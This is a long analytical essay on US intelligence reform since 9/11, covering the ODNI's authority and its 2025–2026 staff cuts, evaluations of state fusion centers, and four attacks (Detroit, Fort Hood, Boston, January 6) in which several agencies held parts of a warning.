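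The DNI was supposed to have the most power over the CIA, which did not belong to any department and whose head reported to the president through the DNI. But the act made the DNI responsible for overseeing relationships with foreign intelligence services, and gave the CIA director the same task under the DNI's "direction", a term it did not define. In May 2009 Dennis Blair, the third DNI, claimed the right to choose his representatives abroad. By custom the CIA's station chief, its senior officer in a country, filled this role, but Blair wanted the option of picking someone from another agency. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his staff to disregard the instruction. The White House did not settle the dispute until November, when it sided with Panetta. Blair resigned the following May.

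The CIA had a reasonable case, since a foreign service may prefer to deal with one American representative it already knows. Still, the dispute is evidence against the view that clearer legal powers would have been enough. Blair could cite a statute, and no cabinet secretary stood between him and Panetta. He lost because the White House preferred Panetta's position, and every agency head could see that they could appeal an instruction from the DNI.

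### The office grows, then shrinks

The 9/11 Commission had imagined a director with a staff of several hundred. The ODNI began with about 1,000 people from elsewhere in the intelligence community, including the NCTC's terrorism analysts and about 500 people who had helped the old director manage the community. The act allowed it to hire 500 more, and by 2024 it had a staff of about 1,750. Harman says that she and her colleagues never envisioned a large staff. She is not certain that the large staff was a better outcome, though she is sure the country is better off with the act.

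Hayden and colleagues defend the size of the ODNI on the grounds that it employs less than 1 percent of the intelligence community's government workforce. That is a poor measure, because a small headquarters can still burden thousands of people with requests for reports. A better defence is that much of the ODNI was never a coordinating staff. The NCTC, which does its own analysis, had more than 1,000 people at its height, according to former officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

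In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, President Donald Trump's DNI, announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to cut nearly half of the office's roughly 1,850 staff and save more than $700 million a year, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. ODNI's press release *ICYMI* (2025) described this as a return to the office's core mission of integrating and overseeing intelligence. More than 500 people had already left by then, MeriTalk reported. The office's exact size is classified and published totals differ, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) put it at about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026.

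Gabbard left on 19 June. Trump replaced her with an acting director, Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator and political ally who had no national security experience, and said he wanted Pulte to start eliminating workers. Because Pulte was only acting, the Senate did not vote on him. The cuts came in rounds:

- In June, Pulte fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. A source told CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* that these people had no tasks or outdated ones.
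- By 25 June the cuts had reached what DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, described as a central part of the office's work, and a senior official was on leave.
- On 10 July, Pulte announced a third round. By late July, about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint estimates, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe.
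- On 28 July, he announced a fifth and "near final" round, hours before the Senate voted on his successor, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

Pulte described the total as "an approximately 30% Staff Reduction from Weeks Ago", in a post quoted by The Daily Wire. If he was counting from the mid-June staff of 1,300, about 900 people remained. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a cap of 650 full-time employees.

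Some of these cuts may have been sensible. Democrats in Congress accepted that the office could lose some staff, though they objected to the administration's approach. But the cuts to the National Intelligence Council show how removing overlap in stages can go wrong. In 2025 the ODNI closed most of its centre on weapons proliferation and biological threats, arguing that people on the council already followed the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A year later, Pulte cut deeply into the council. The senior officers known to have left covered other subjects, so the weapons specialists may have stayed, but the ODNI had justified closing the centre by relying on a backup that the next director was free to remove.

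Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and financial regulator, became DNI on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by late October he had introduced sweeping changes to undo the work of his last two predecessors. By then Clayton also led the White House's new group on AI.

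Within about fifteen months, under one president, two heads of the office cut it and a third began reversing their cuts. Bush's support had given McConnell more power than the law did. Trump's hostility weakened the office just as easily, and he did not need Congress to change the law. Much of the staff was on loan from other agencies, so a director could order them back.

A basis in statute gave the centres only limited protection. Congress had created both the NCTC and the proliferation centre in the same act. The NCTC was largely intact after the summer, but Gabbard shrank the proliferation centre.

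A president's choice of director can also affect whether the agencies share what they know. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CBS News that the intelligence community was terrified of showing information to Pulte. Warner was a political opponent, and his remark does not prove that any agency withheld a report. If he was right, though, the agencies were afraid to share information with the official whose job was to bring it together.

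### The House committee's verdict

On 31 August 2026, four weeks after Clayton took office, the House Intelligence Committee published its review of the reforms. Its members "strongly" supported having a DNI and said the case for one was as compelling as after the attacks, but they had three concerns about how well the arrangement worked.

One criticism was that directors of national intelligence (DNIs) had managed the intelligence community inconsistently. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the committee that in 2011 the 9/11 Commission's two chairmen had called the DNI's role over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous". Hoffman thought little had changed since then.

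The committee also worried that the ODNI had become bloated. Jamil Jaffer, who runs a national security institute at George Mason University, wanted it to become a small "tiger team" focused on budgets, authorities and integration. But members noted fears that the recent cuts would leave the office less able to oversee and connect the agencies.

The remaining concern was whether the DNI was the president's main intelligence adviser. Some presidents have relied more on the CIA director, and people interviewed for the review said the main adviser seemed to change with every administration. This had left officials unsure who led the intelligence community. Strengthening the DNI's advisory role could make the management problem worse, because a DNI who spends more time with the president has less time for the agencies.

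To strengthen the office, the committee wanted Congress to give the DNI more authority over the whole intelligence community's budget. A director could then move money to new threats and stop agencies from protecting old programmes. Members also wanted more centres where staff from several agencies would work on particular problems, all without extra bureaucracy. The budget proposal appears in the body of the review but is not among its 20 numbered recommendations, which suggests members were less ready to commit to it.

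It is hard to give a director more power and a smaller staff. The agencies spend more than $100 billion a year, and a director who decides how to divide that money needs people to check what each agency asks for. Jaffer's proposal is the most workable, because it would drop other work to free staff for the budget.

The committee is not a neutral judge, because it oversees the ODNI and its leaders in 2004, Harman and the Republican Peter Hoekstra, helped negotiate the act. It also writes the bills that authorise intelligence spending, so it could gain influence over the armed services committees if more defence intelligence money came under the DNI. But its members also reported that the agencies still hoard information after 25 years, which reflects poorly on the committee's own oversight.

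John Sipher, a former CIA officer, drew the opposite conclusion from the office's recent history and argued for dismantling it. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted him as saying it had become "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized". This is a serious problem for the committee's budget plan, under which the DNI would use the new authority "at the direction of the President". A director with full control of the budget could have overruled the Pentagon in 2005, but could also cut the funding of an agency whose analysis the president disliked. The Energy and State departments could dissent in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes partly because the CIA did not control their budgets.

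Abolishing the ODNI would not remove political pressure, since the president also chooses the heads of the CIA and the departments. But a president would have to pressure several of them instead of one.

### What the office can take credit for

Some of the improvement began before there was a DNI. McLaughlin told senators in August 2004 that the agencies were already working together, sharing information and coordinating with the armed forces more closely than the 9/11 Commission had recognised. The government had been pooling terrorism reports in one centre since 2003. Robert Mueller was already rebuilding the FBI's intelligence work, which the House committee counts among the successes of the period. The attacks had alarmed officials everywhere, and Congress was paying for more people and equipment. Those changes would probably have continued for some years without a new director.

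Crediting the office with preventing attacks is even harder. Collins thinks the reforms might have exposed the September 11 plot at several points had they existed in the late 1990s. The House Intelligence Committee says the NCTC helped prevent large-scale attacks over the following 25 years. Both may be right, but in the same period the United States fought al-Qaeda abroad, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and the FBI changed its priorities. The committee rightly points out that successful operations often stay secret, but this also means outsiders cannot check its claim.

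Technology accounts for some of the progress in sharing, because an analyst can read another agency's reports far more easily on a common network than by asking for copies. A coordinator can help by setting common standards, and Hayden and colleagues found that connecting people through technology met less resistance than issuing orders. Yet in 2026 the House committee was still asking for systems that would let the agencies share data in real time, so the ODNI had at best done part of this job.

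The office's best claim to credit is in analysis. Hadley and Allen, writing in the CIA special issue, say that before the reforms the president's daily briefing and similar reports often left out the views of agencies other than the CIA or gave them too little weight. The DNI took charge of the briefing and of the National Intelligence Council. Hayden and colleagues say that analysts across the community now contribute more regularly to the briefing and the joint estimates. This addresses one of the faults behind the Iraq estimate, and the CIA had little reason to fix it alone because the old arrangement favoured its own analysts. There is no measure of whether the reports became more accurate.

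The DNI also set up a programme for officers to work outside their own agencies, modelled on the Goldwater-Nichols rules for the armed forces. An agency that lends out a good officer loses that officer's work to another agency, so a central office was probably necessary. The programme has not gone as far as its designers hoped. Two of them, Ronald Sanders and Michael Richter, called in 2024 for a more formal and centralised system for senior leaders, and in 2026 the House committee was still recommending more incentives for officers to serve outside their agencies.

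Results were weaker where the director had to persuade others. The House committee found that most parts of the community still worked in "agency-centric cultures", and that some agencies had added controls on who could see their information because of disputes over territory. The 9/11 Commission had hoped a strong director would end habits like these.

The DNI therefore did best with things the office controlled, such as the briefing and the estimates, and worst with other agencies' money and information. This supports those who wanted a stronger director in 2004, but only in part, because the tasks differed in more than who controlled them. The estimates were joint products long before 2005, and the analysts who wrote them were used to working together. The Pentagon fought hardest to keep control of the money. A DNI with full control of the defence agencies' budgets would have faced opponents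 with much more to lose than the CIA lost when it gave up the briefing.

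## Did pooling information in fusion centers catch more?

After the attacks of 2001, state and local governments began opening fusion centers to share information. No DNI controlled these centers. If pooling information helps agencies notice dangers, the centers should have found some that no single agency could see in its own records.

### From a police officer to the FBI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013) counted 77 fusion centers in January 2013. Most of their staff are analysts and officers from state and local agencies, usually the police. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also sends intelligence officers to many centers. States and cities own and run the centers and decide what they work on. Federal agencies contribute grants, staff, security clearances and access to their computer networks.

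Suppose a police officer finds a man filming the guards' shift change at a chemical plant. A suspicious activity report on him would normally travel like this:

1. The officer writes down what happened, and the police department sends the report to the fusion center.
2. An analyst compares it with other records and decides whether the man's behaviour reasonably suggests planning for terrorism or a related crime.
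3. If it does, the analyst enters the report in a national database, through an FBI system called eGuardian, where other centers and federal agencies can find it.
4. A Joint Terrorism Task Force, a local team of FBI agents and officers from other agencies, decides whether to investigate.

GAO compared five kinds of local office that share such information and found that only the task forces investigate terrorism, so they are responsible for acting on a warning. A fusion center can help them notice a danger but cannot make them act on it.

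Federal agencies also send information to the police through fusion centers. Officials at all ten centers GAO interviewed said their analysts added a state or local perspective to it.

Few fusion centers work only on terrorism. In 2011, 63 of 72 told DHS that their mission included all crimes, 54 that it included counterterrorism, and five that it was exclusively counterterrorism. The wider mission makes sense for the states, because terrorist plots are much rarer than other crimes. But that breadth makes it hard to tell how much protection against terrorism the federal grants buy.

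### What Senate investigators found in 610 reports

The harshest evaluation came from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in October 2012, after a two-year inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The investigators read 610 draft intelligence reports from April 2009 through April 2010, not suspicious activity reports. DHS officers and others had written the drafts from information at fusion centers, for use by DHS and the intelligence community.

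DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of the 610 reports, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy. DHS published 386 unclassified reports, but only about a quarter (94) had any connection to terrorism. Some of those 94 repeated news stories or information that the FBI had already shared faster. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot.

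They also could not establish what the centers had cost. DHS's estimates of federal spending from 2003 to 2011 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, not counting what state and local governments spent. With a range that wide, DHS could not have calculated what it was paying for each useful report.

One case in the Senate study shows how pooling can spread a mistake. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion center reported that someone in Russia had hacked into a local water utility and broken a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The analysts had linked the pump failure to an unrelated login from months earlier, made by a contractor on holiday in Russia.

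Among the fusion centers' successes, DHS cited their help in uncovering the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. But when Colorado's fusion center joined the investigation, the FBI was already pursuing the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, because of an intercepted email. Such help can be valuable, but it is not evidence that the center noticed something everyone else had missed.

Thirteen months without exposing a plot is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the centers' reports exposed one plot a year on average, at random times, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of exposing none in thirteen months. The Senate study is much stronger evidence about the reports' quality, because it covered hundreds of them and most had nothing to do with terrorism.

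### The replies

DHS called the study outdated, inaccurate and too focused on the information the centers produced, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. It said the investigators had ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The National Fusion Center Association and several police organisations also objected that the study judged the centers by a small part of their work.

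The complaint about age has some force, since the newest reports were more than two years old when the study came out. The complaint about scope is stronger, because a center that gets a federal warning to the right police chief may do a lot of good without drafting an intelligence report for Washington. But DHS had no reliable figures on those benefits, so it was asking Congress to take them on trust.

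Even the subcommittee's parent committee rejected its conclusions and issued a statement praising the centers for playing a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", as Dansky (2012) recounts on the American Civil Liberties Union's website. The fact-checking site PolitiFact gave weight to the Senate study because it was long, independent and bipartisan, but thought the objections made sweeping generalisations difficult. It concluded that the government had kept its promise to share more intelligence, but that there were serious questions about how effective the sharing was.

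Nine months later, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee released their own study of centers around the country, announced in *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013). Their staff thought the network was worth having but was not working as cohesively as it should. They wanted a national strategy written mainly by the states and cities that owned the centers. The committee's follow-up, *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), still contained recommendations about federal funding, the centers' analysis and their access to federal information.

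The Senate and House studies are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests because they had different aims. The Senate investigators examined what the federal government had received from the centers, while the House staff looked for ways to improve a network they already supported. Neither study compared places with fusion centers to similar places without them.

### Privacy

Some of the drafts in the Senate study described people doing nothing illegal. One covered a Muslim community group's reading list, and others covered Americans speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting. The investigators also found that DHS had kept reports indefinitely after deciding not to send them out because of privacy or civil liberties concerns. This broke DHS's own policies and the Privacy Act, according to a summary in the ACLU's *Intelligence Effort Named Citizens, Not Terrorists*.

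Supporters of the centers could cite the cancellations as evidence that the safeguards worked, because reviewers had stopped many of the worst drafts. The government had also made privacy policies a condition of its grants to the centers. These are partial answers. Canceling a report stops it from circulating further, but this only weakly protects the person it describes if the agency keeps the file.

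Critics faulted many of the same reports for invading privacy and for being of little use. An account of a parenting talk, for example, intrudes on people's lives and gives an analyst nothing to work with. A stricter test for what officers may report would have excluded it without weakening security. Other reports involve a real trade-off, because the man filming the chemical plant may be a terrorist or a photographer. The earlier calculation of false alarms counted the work they create for the owner who has to check them. At fusion centers, false alarms also harm people who never learn that a report about them exists.

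### Five kinds of office, doing much the same work

By 2013 the fusion centers had a lot of company. GAO counted 268 local units of five kinds:

- **Fusion centers**, owned by states and cities.
- **Joint Terrorism Task Forces**, which the FBI had expanded from 35 to 103 since the attacks.
- **Field Intelligence Groups**, teams of FBI analysts and agents in each of the bureau's 56 field offices.
- **Regional Information Sharing Systems centers**, which support police investigations of all kinds of crime.
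- **Drug intelligence centers**, which support investigations of trafficking in areas the government has singled out for attention.

GAO's staff examined 37 of these units in eight urban areas. They counted an overlap when two or more kinds of unit in one area did the same sort of work on the same subject for similar customers. All but three units overlapped with another. There were 91 overlaps in analysis, such as writing threat assessments, and 32 in support for investigations. Of the 91 overlaps in analysis, 88 involved a fusion center, and 54 of those also involved an FBI intelligence group. In seven of the eight areas, the fusion center and the FBI group both distributed counterterrorism information.

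Those numbers show that overlap was common, but not how much it cost, because GAO recorded only whether a unit did a kind of work, not how often or how well. Two offices that each send out one bulletin a year count the same as two that each send hundreds. GAO also warned that its findings for the eight areas might not hold elsewhere.

The study's most useful evidence comes from police agencies that received the information. Of the seven that GAO interviewed, officials at three said similar reports from more than one office helped them confirm the facts, and officials at four said the repetition was a burden. One official had devised procedures to keep his inbox from filling up, because a full inbox would reject new emails, including important ones. Similar reports also confirm nothing if both offices are passing on the same federal bulletin. Several agencies had the same problem when they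 relied on Curveball's reports about Iraq.

GAO also found three separate computer systems for preventing clashes between police operations. Before a raid, officers enter the time and place, and the system warns them if another agency has plans nearby. This protects officers from running into, or even shooting at, colleagues they do not recognise. But if two agencies use unconnected systems, neither gets a warning. If agencies chose among three unconnected systems at random, the systems would miss two-thirds of clashes between pairs of agencies. The actual choice depended partly on the region, and the programmes had begun connecting two of the systems but had no deadline for connecting the third.

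The product rule, under which each overseer has its own chance of seeing a danger, does not apply to systems that match records. Such a system can find a conflict between two records only if it has both, so dividing the records among several systems makes each one worse at finding conflicts. Pooling helps most clearly in these cases, as it would have with the scattered records on Hazmi and Mihdhar.

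GAO recommended that the agencies hold local units accountable for coordinating with one another. DHS agreed. The Justice Department broadly accepted the aim but said it was already doing this. GAO did not think the department's existing efforts were enough.

### On and off the high-risk list

In January 2005, GAO added terrorism-related information sharing to the list it publishes every two years of government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major change. According to GAO's *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*, the government was having serious difficulty analysing important information and getting it to federal, state and local partners in time to be useful.

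GAO removed terrorism-related information sharing from its High-Risk List in February 2017. *High-Risk Series* (2017) gives five criteria for removal: committed leaders, enough capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. For information sharing, these became nine actions, described in GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing*. Agencies had to show, for example, that their leaders had enough authority, that they were working out costs, and that they used milestones to track progress. One action concerned measures of how much sharing had improved, but an agency could satisfy it by showing that it was still developing them.

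Removal therefore meant that GAO judged the government to have a functioning system for managing the problem. It did not mean that agencies were sharing everything they should, or that sharing had exposed more plots. Chris Mihm, who led the work on the list, said in an interview published by GAO (2017) that the risk had not gone away but was "being effectively managed".

A month after the removal, the DOJ inspector general and two counterparts published a joint review of domestic counterterrorism information sharing. They praised the agencies' commitment but found several things to fix. HSToday's *Domestic Sharing of CT Intel Needs More Work* lists problems within DHS, including disunity among its intelligence offices, the number of staff in the field, the process for approving reports, and poor access to classified systems outside Washington. These were obstacles to the sharing that the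 nine actions were supposed to support.

The management system did not last either. IRTPA provided for a programme manager to oversee the information sharing environment and report to Congress. GAO later found, as MeriTalk reported, that nobody had been in that role to assess the results since 2017, the same year the government got credit for managing the risk well. It was therefore unclear whether the sharing projects were meeting their goals.

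### Why agencies still hold back

The House Intelligence Committee's 2026 review was more positive than the Senate study about progress in information sharing. It found that sharing had "greatly improved" since the attacks and that the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations was no longer impassable. But critical gaps remained, especially between federal agencies and their state and local partners.

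Classification causes some of these gaps. A report may contain a warning that a police department needs, but an officer without the right clearance cannot read it. Officials may also classify information more highly than its contents justify, which the committee called "a durable problem". An agency can restrict a report further by putting it in a compartment, which only people on an approved list can open. The committee found that new compartments had slowed work on some threats.

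Agencies can also keep information to themselves without classifying it. Some had recently been writing more reports that their own leaders could see but other agencies could not. Details from operations sometimes never left the agency because they were not important enough for a formal report. Even when that is the right decision about each detail, it can leave a gap, because a minor fact in one agency's files may explain a puzzle in another's, which is why agencies pool information. The committee's example was the CIA's unshared cables about Mihdhar.

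The 9/11 Commission had blamed poor information sharing on incentives. Officials risked prosecution, lawsuits or discipline for sharing too much, and got little reward for sharing well. The same is largely true today. A leak leads to an investigation, but withholding a useful report rarely does, because the people who needed it do not know it exists. The committee suggested tougher criminal penalties for leaks, reasoning that leaks encourage agencies to restrict access. Tougher penalties might make agencies more willing to share, but they could also make individual officials more cautious unless the government clearly protects those who share information properly.

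To help with these problems, the committee recommended that the ODNI look for ways to share more intelligence at an unclassified level and consider whether AI could help reduce overclassification. It also recommended that the DNI explore working more closely with fusion centers, possibly by placing expert analysts from the intelligence agencies in them. Finally, it wanted agencies to judge success by "mission outcomes", meaning results that several agencies had achieved together, rather than by which one could claim credit.

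Putting federal analysts in the centers could partly solve the classification problem, because they could read secret reports and tell local colleagues whatever was safe to share. It would also take scarce experts away from their current jobs, and the recommendation includes no estimate of how many more threats they would find in the centers.

### What a proper test would need

Most of these evaluations measured activity. The Senate investigators counted reports, GAO counted overlaps and management actions, and DHS assessed what the centers were able to do. GAO had recommended standard measures of the centers' results and value, and DHS agreed. DHS's *2013 Fusion Center Assessment* described its annual reviews as part of "an objective basis to demonstrate the value" of the centers. But those reviews largely checked whether centers had the plans, procedures and trained staff they were supposed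 to have, which does not show whether they found threats.

The House Intelligence Committee's proposed measures have a similar weakness. Despite the emphasis on outcomes, its examples of what to reward include taking part in multi-agency assessments and taking assignments at other agencies. These are activities, though they may lead to better results.

According to the public evidence, fusion centers have moved more information between levels of government and helped with some investigations. None of these evaluations shows that they regularly find plots that the FBI and other agencies would have missed. That is a poor return if DHS's highest spending estimate is right, but preventing a single attack on the scale of 9/11 would have justified the spending many times over.

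A better study would start with a list of every serious plot and attack over perhaps ten years, including the ones nobody stopped, instead of with the centers' reports. For each one, researchers would find out who first had relevant information, when they passed it on, and whether another agency already knew. They would also need to examine a sample of the reports that analysts rejected, because a center's records of its successes cannot show what it missed.

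Even then, there might be too few plots to compare one center with another. If the country had ten serious plots a year and 80 centers, the average center would see one every eight years. Officials could create more cases by staging tests. They could plant harmless but realistic records in several agencies' files, so that only someone who combined them would see a threat, then measure how many centers noticed, how long the warning took to reach a task force, and whether the task force acted. They could also give similar tests to the FBI alone to see what the centers added, and include innocent coincidences, like the contractor's holiday in Russia, to measure false alarms.

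Secrecy makes such studies harder for outsiders, but GAO and the inspectors general employ people with security clearances who could examine the classified cases and publish only the totals.

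## When several agencies held the same warning, who acted?

Fusion centers can share a warning with more people, but one of them still has to act on it. Official inquiries have reconstructed four cases since 2004 in which several US offices held parts of a warning but did not stop the attackers: a failed airliner bombing and a shooting at an army base, both in 2009, the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

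An official who did less because he thought somebody else was doing the work would be evidence that agencies relied on one another. So would two offices that each believed the other was responsible. An attack that gets past several agencies is weaker evidence, because all of them may have been overloaded or wrong for the same reason.

### Detroit: two agencies with the same job

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to bomb a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, and people on board overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told US embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. US agencies also had reports about al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the Yemen-based group behind the plot, and about an associate of the group who was probably Abdulmutallab.

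Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all of this, according to the White House's summary of its review (2010). Both agencies also had a duty to connect the reports. The NCTC had the primary role, while the CIA analysed terrorism intelligence mainly to support operations abroad and warn its own leaders. The White House called this overlap "intentional redundancy" and thought it should have provided an extra layer of protection, but no single part of the government took responsibility for the threat and followed it through.

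The findings in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) stress that Congress meant the NCTC to have the primary role, and do not call the overlap deliberate. But two Republican members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, added that analysts repeated one another's work by design, to catch "oversights by any one agency". The two senators considered this a valuable check, as long as one agency had ultimate responsibility.

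Congress had made the NCTC the lead agency five years earlier, but the NCTC told the committee that no one entity had "sole responsibility" for piecing the intelligence together or for failing to do so. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats. No single office there examined the rest, and nobody there was responsible for this warning.

The committee listed 14 points of failure. The table sorts them by the stage at which they occurred.

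| Stage | Points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 7 | CIA and NCTC staff searched too little, did not connect the reports, or concentrated on threats in Yemen. The NSA missed chances to collect more. |
| Passing on | 4 | The CIA did not circulate key reporting until after the attack. A wrongly configured computer profile hid reports from an FBI analyst. |
| Noticing and passing on | 1 | Analysts neither connected nor fully circulated reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab. |
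| Acting | 2 | The State Department did not revoke his visa, and officials did not put him on a watchlist. |

Most of the failures were therefore failures to notice. But noticing this plot took work, because no single report revealed it. An analyst who saw one report had to look for the others, and people can leave that job to someone else, just as they can leave a phone call to a neighbour. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) found that this happened at each step of watchlisting, where "someone assumes that someone else took the hard substantive look".

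Embassy officials had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly list. Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided the evidence was too thin, but the NCTC normally processed nominations without looking for more evidence. The State Department could have revoked his visa on its own authority, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to judge who was dangerous. It also failed to find the visa at first, because someone had left a letter out of his name.

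The two agencies' judgements were not independent either. Analysts at the CIA, the NCTC and the NSA were all focused on attacks in Yemen, which made them less likely to see a threat to the United States. This shared focus would have weakened the backup even if nobody had shirked.

Officers told the Intelligence Community Review Panel that the overlap between the CIA and the NCTC had played no direct role. As in the intercom experiment, such denials do not settle whether it did. The panel had at first seen the overlap as healthy competition, but it came to doubt the officers' account. It thought the competition wasted the energy of two organisations that drew on the same pool of analysts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, much of the tension concerned the president's daily briefing, including who took the lead on it.

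The panel considered merging the two groups of analysts but decided that their legal powers and access to data were too different. In April 2010 the DNI, Dennis Blair, issued a directive setting out each agency's role. The panel approved of it but noted that there had been many earlier attempts to do the same.

### Fort Hood: two offices, one lead

Seven weeks before the Detroit attack, Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The FBI's task force in San Diego was investigating Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric, and since December 2008 had been reading messages to him from someone using Hasan's name. In the first, Hasan asked whether a Muslim in the US military who attacked fellow soldiers would be a martyr. Hasan worked in Washington, so on 7 January 2009 San Diego sent the lead to the task force there.

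A Washington supervisor took nearly 50 days to assign San Diego's lead on Hasan. The officer who received it waited another 90 days, until the day the work was due, and then finished it in four hours. He found army records praising Hasan's research on Islam and concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. He did not interview Hasan or contact Hasan's commanders. The San Diego agent thought this looked "a little slim", and Washington offered to reassess the case if San Diego asked for something specific. The San Diego agent asked a military colleague on his task force to phone the Washington officer rather than taking the dispute to his own supervisor, and neither office did anything more.

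William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, led an independent investigation at the FBI's request. The Webster Commission found that the San Diego office thought the Washington office was responsible for Hasan, while Washington treated him as part of San Diego's investigation. By custom, the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but the FBI had never put this in writing.

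The same confusion affected the search for further evidence. San Diego reviewed 16 more messages between the two men without connecting them to the lead. Washington expected San Diego to forward anything important. San Diego assumed Washington had checked the database containing the messages, but the Washington officer did not know the database existed. His supervisor later said that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages.

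This is the clearest evidence of diffusion of responsibility in the four cases. Both offices belonged to the FBI, so putting one agency in charge would not have solved the problem, though a written rule about which office was responsible for a lead might have. It is less clear whether better handling would have prevented the shooting. The commission declined to speculate, and it found nothing in Hasan's personal email from the two weeks before the attack that pointed to imminent violence.

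### Boston: an owner who closed the case

In March 2011, Russia's Federal Security Service warned the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived in the Boston area, was a radical Islamist preparing to join underground groups in Russia. An agent on the FBI's Boston task force searched databases and interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry in June. It twice asked the Russians for more information, but investigators later found no record of a reply.

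In September the Russians gave the CIA essentially the same warning. The CIA sent it to the FBI, the State Department, DHS and the NCTC, and the NCTC added Tsarnaev to the terrorist watchlist. In April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200.

The inspectors general of the intelligence community, the CIA, the Justice Department and DHS jointly reviewed the case and concluded that the agencies had generally shared information and followed procedures properly (Inspectors General, 2014). The FBI agent was also clearly responsible for the lead, and he did more with it than Washington had done with the lead on Hasan. The inspectors general thought he could have been more thorough, for example by asking Tsarnaev about any plans to visit Russia.

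The main doubt is about what happened after the FBI closed the inquiry. In January 2012, Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as predicted in the warning. A border officer on the Boston task force received an alert. He usually told the FBI agent about such alerts in person or left a sticky note, but neither man could remember whether the officer had done so this time. The inspectors general thought he most likely had.

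The FBI agent said that news of the trip would not have changed what he did, because he had closed the case and the FBI had already asked the Russians for more information. His supervisor would probably have reopened it, and the FBI's representative in Moscow called the trip "huge". The inspectors general agreed that the trip warranted further investigation. If the agent did get the message, he was responsible for the warning and decided it did not matter. Nothing suggests that he was leaving the work to somebody else.

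Others relied on the FBI agent's judgement. When an immigration officer asked about Tsarnaev's application for citizenship, the agent replied that Tsarnaev was not a national security concern, and the application went back to normal processing. Another FBI unit had learned of the closed inquiry but did not tell the NCTC. The inspectors general concluded that telling the NCTC might have led to Tsarnaev's removal from the watchlist. Sharing the FBI's conclusion could therefore have weakened a separate safeguard.

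The International Business Times reported that Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, told Congress that his officers on the task force could search all the databases but that nobody had told them about this inquiry. Access to shared databases is of little use when officers have no reason to search them.

### 6 January: many warnings and no agreed leader

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to disrupt the certification of his election defeat. GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) examined ten federal agencies and found that all had identified potential threats of violence. The FBI and the Capitol Police had identified threats they considered credible, meaning specific enough to act on.

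The agencies did not all have the same warning. GAO's *Capitol Attack* of May 2022, an earlier report in the series, found that seven agencies had seen signs that extremists might commit or incite violence, but only two had identified the Capitol or Congress as a target.

Agencies also failed to pass on much of the information. The FBI issued only two limited reports about January 6, 2021, both from field offices outside Washington on the evening before. DHS's intelligence office issued none. The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) reported that, in at least one case, the DHS office didn't share information because it assumed the Capitol Police were getting it from other agencies. This is a clear example of diffusion of responsibility, though it is the only one the committee staff cite.

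Officials disagreed about who was in charge on January 6, 2021. The Defense Department thought the Justice Department was leading, but Justice Department and FBI officials said nobody had named a lead agency. DHS could have designated the day a National Special Security Event, which would have put the Secret Service in the lead, but it did not. After the attack on the Capitol, officials from several agencies blamed one another.

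The Capitol Police, however, had a clear duty to protect the building. They knew protesters might be armed and target Congress, but GAO found that they still planned for a manageable, largely nonviolent protest. They also did not share threat reports with their frontline officers. Their chief later acknowledged "systemic deficiencies" in intelligence gathering and planning before the attack, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog report pans Capitol Police over Jan. 6 threat sharing* (2023). With better information, they might have prepared differently, but their failure shows that an agency can have both a warning and the duty to act on it, and still not act.

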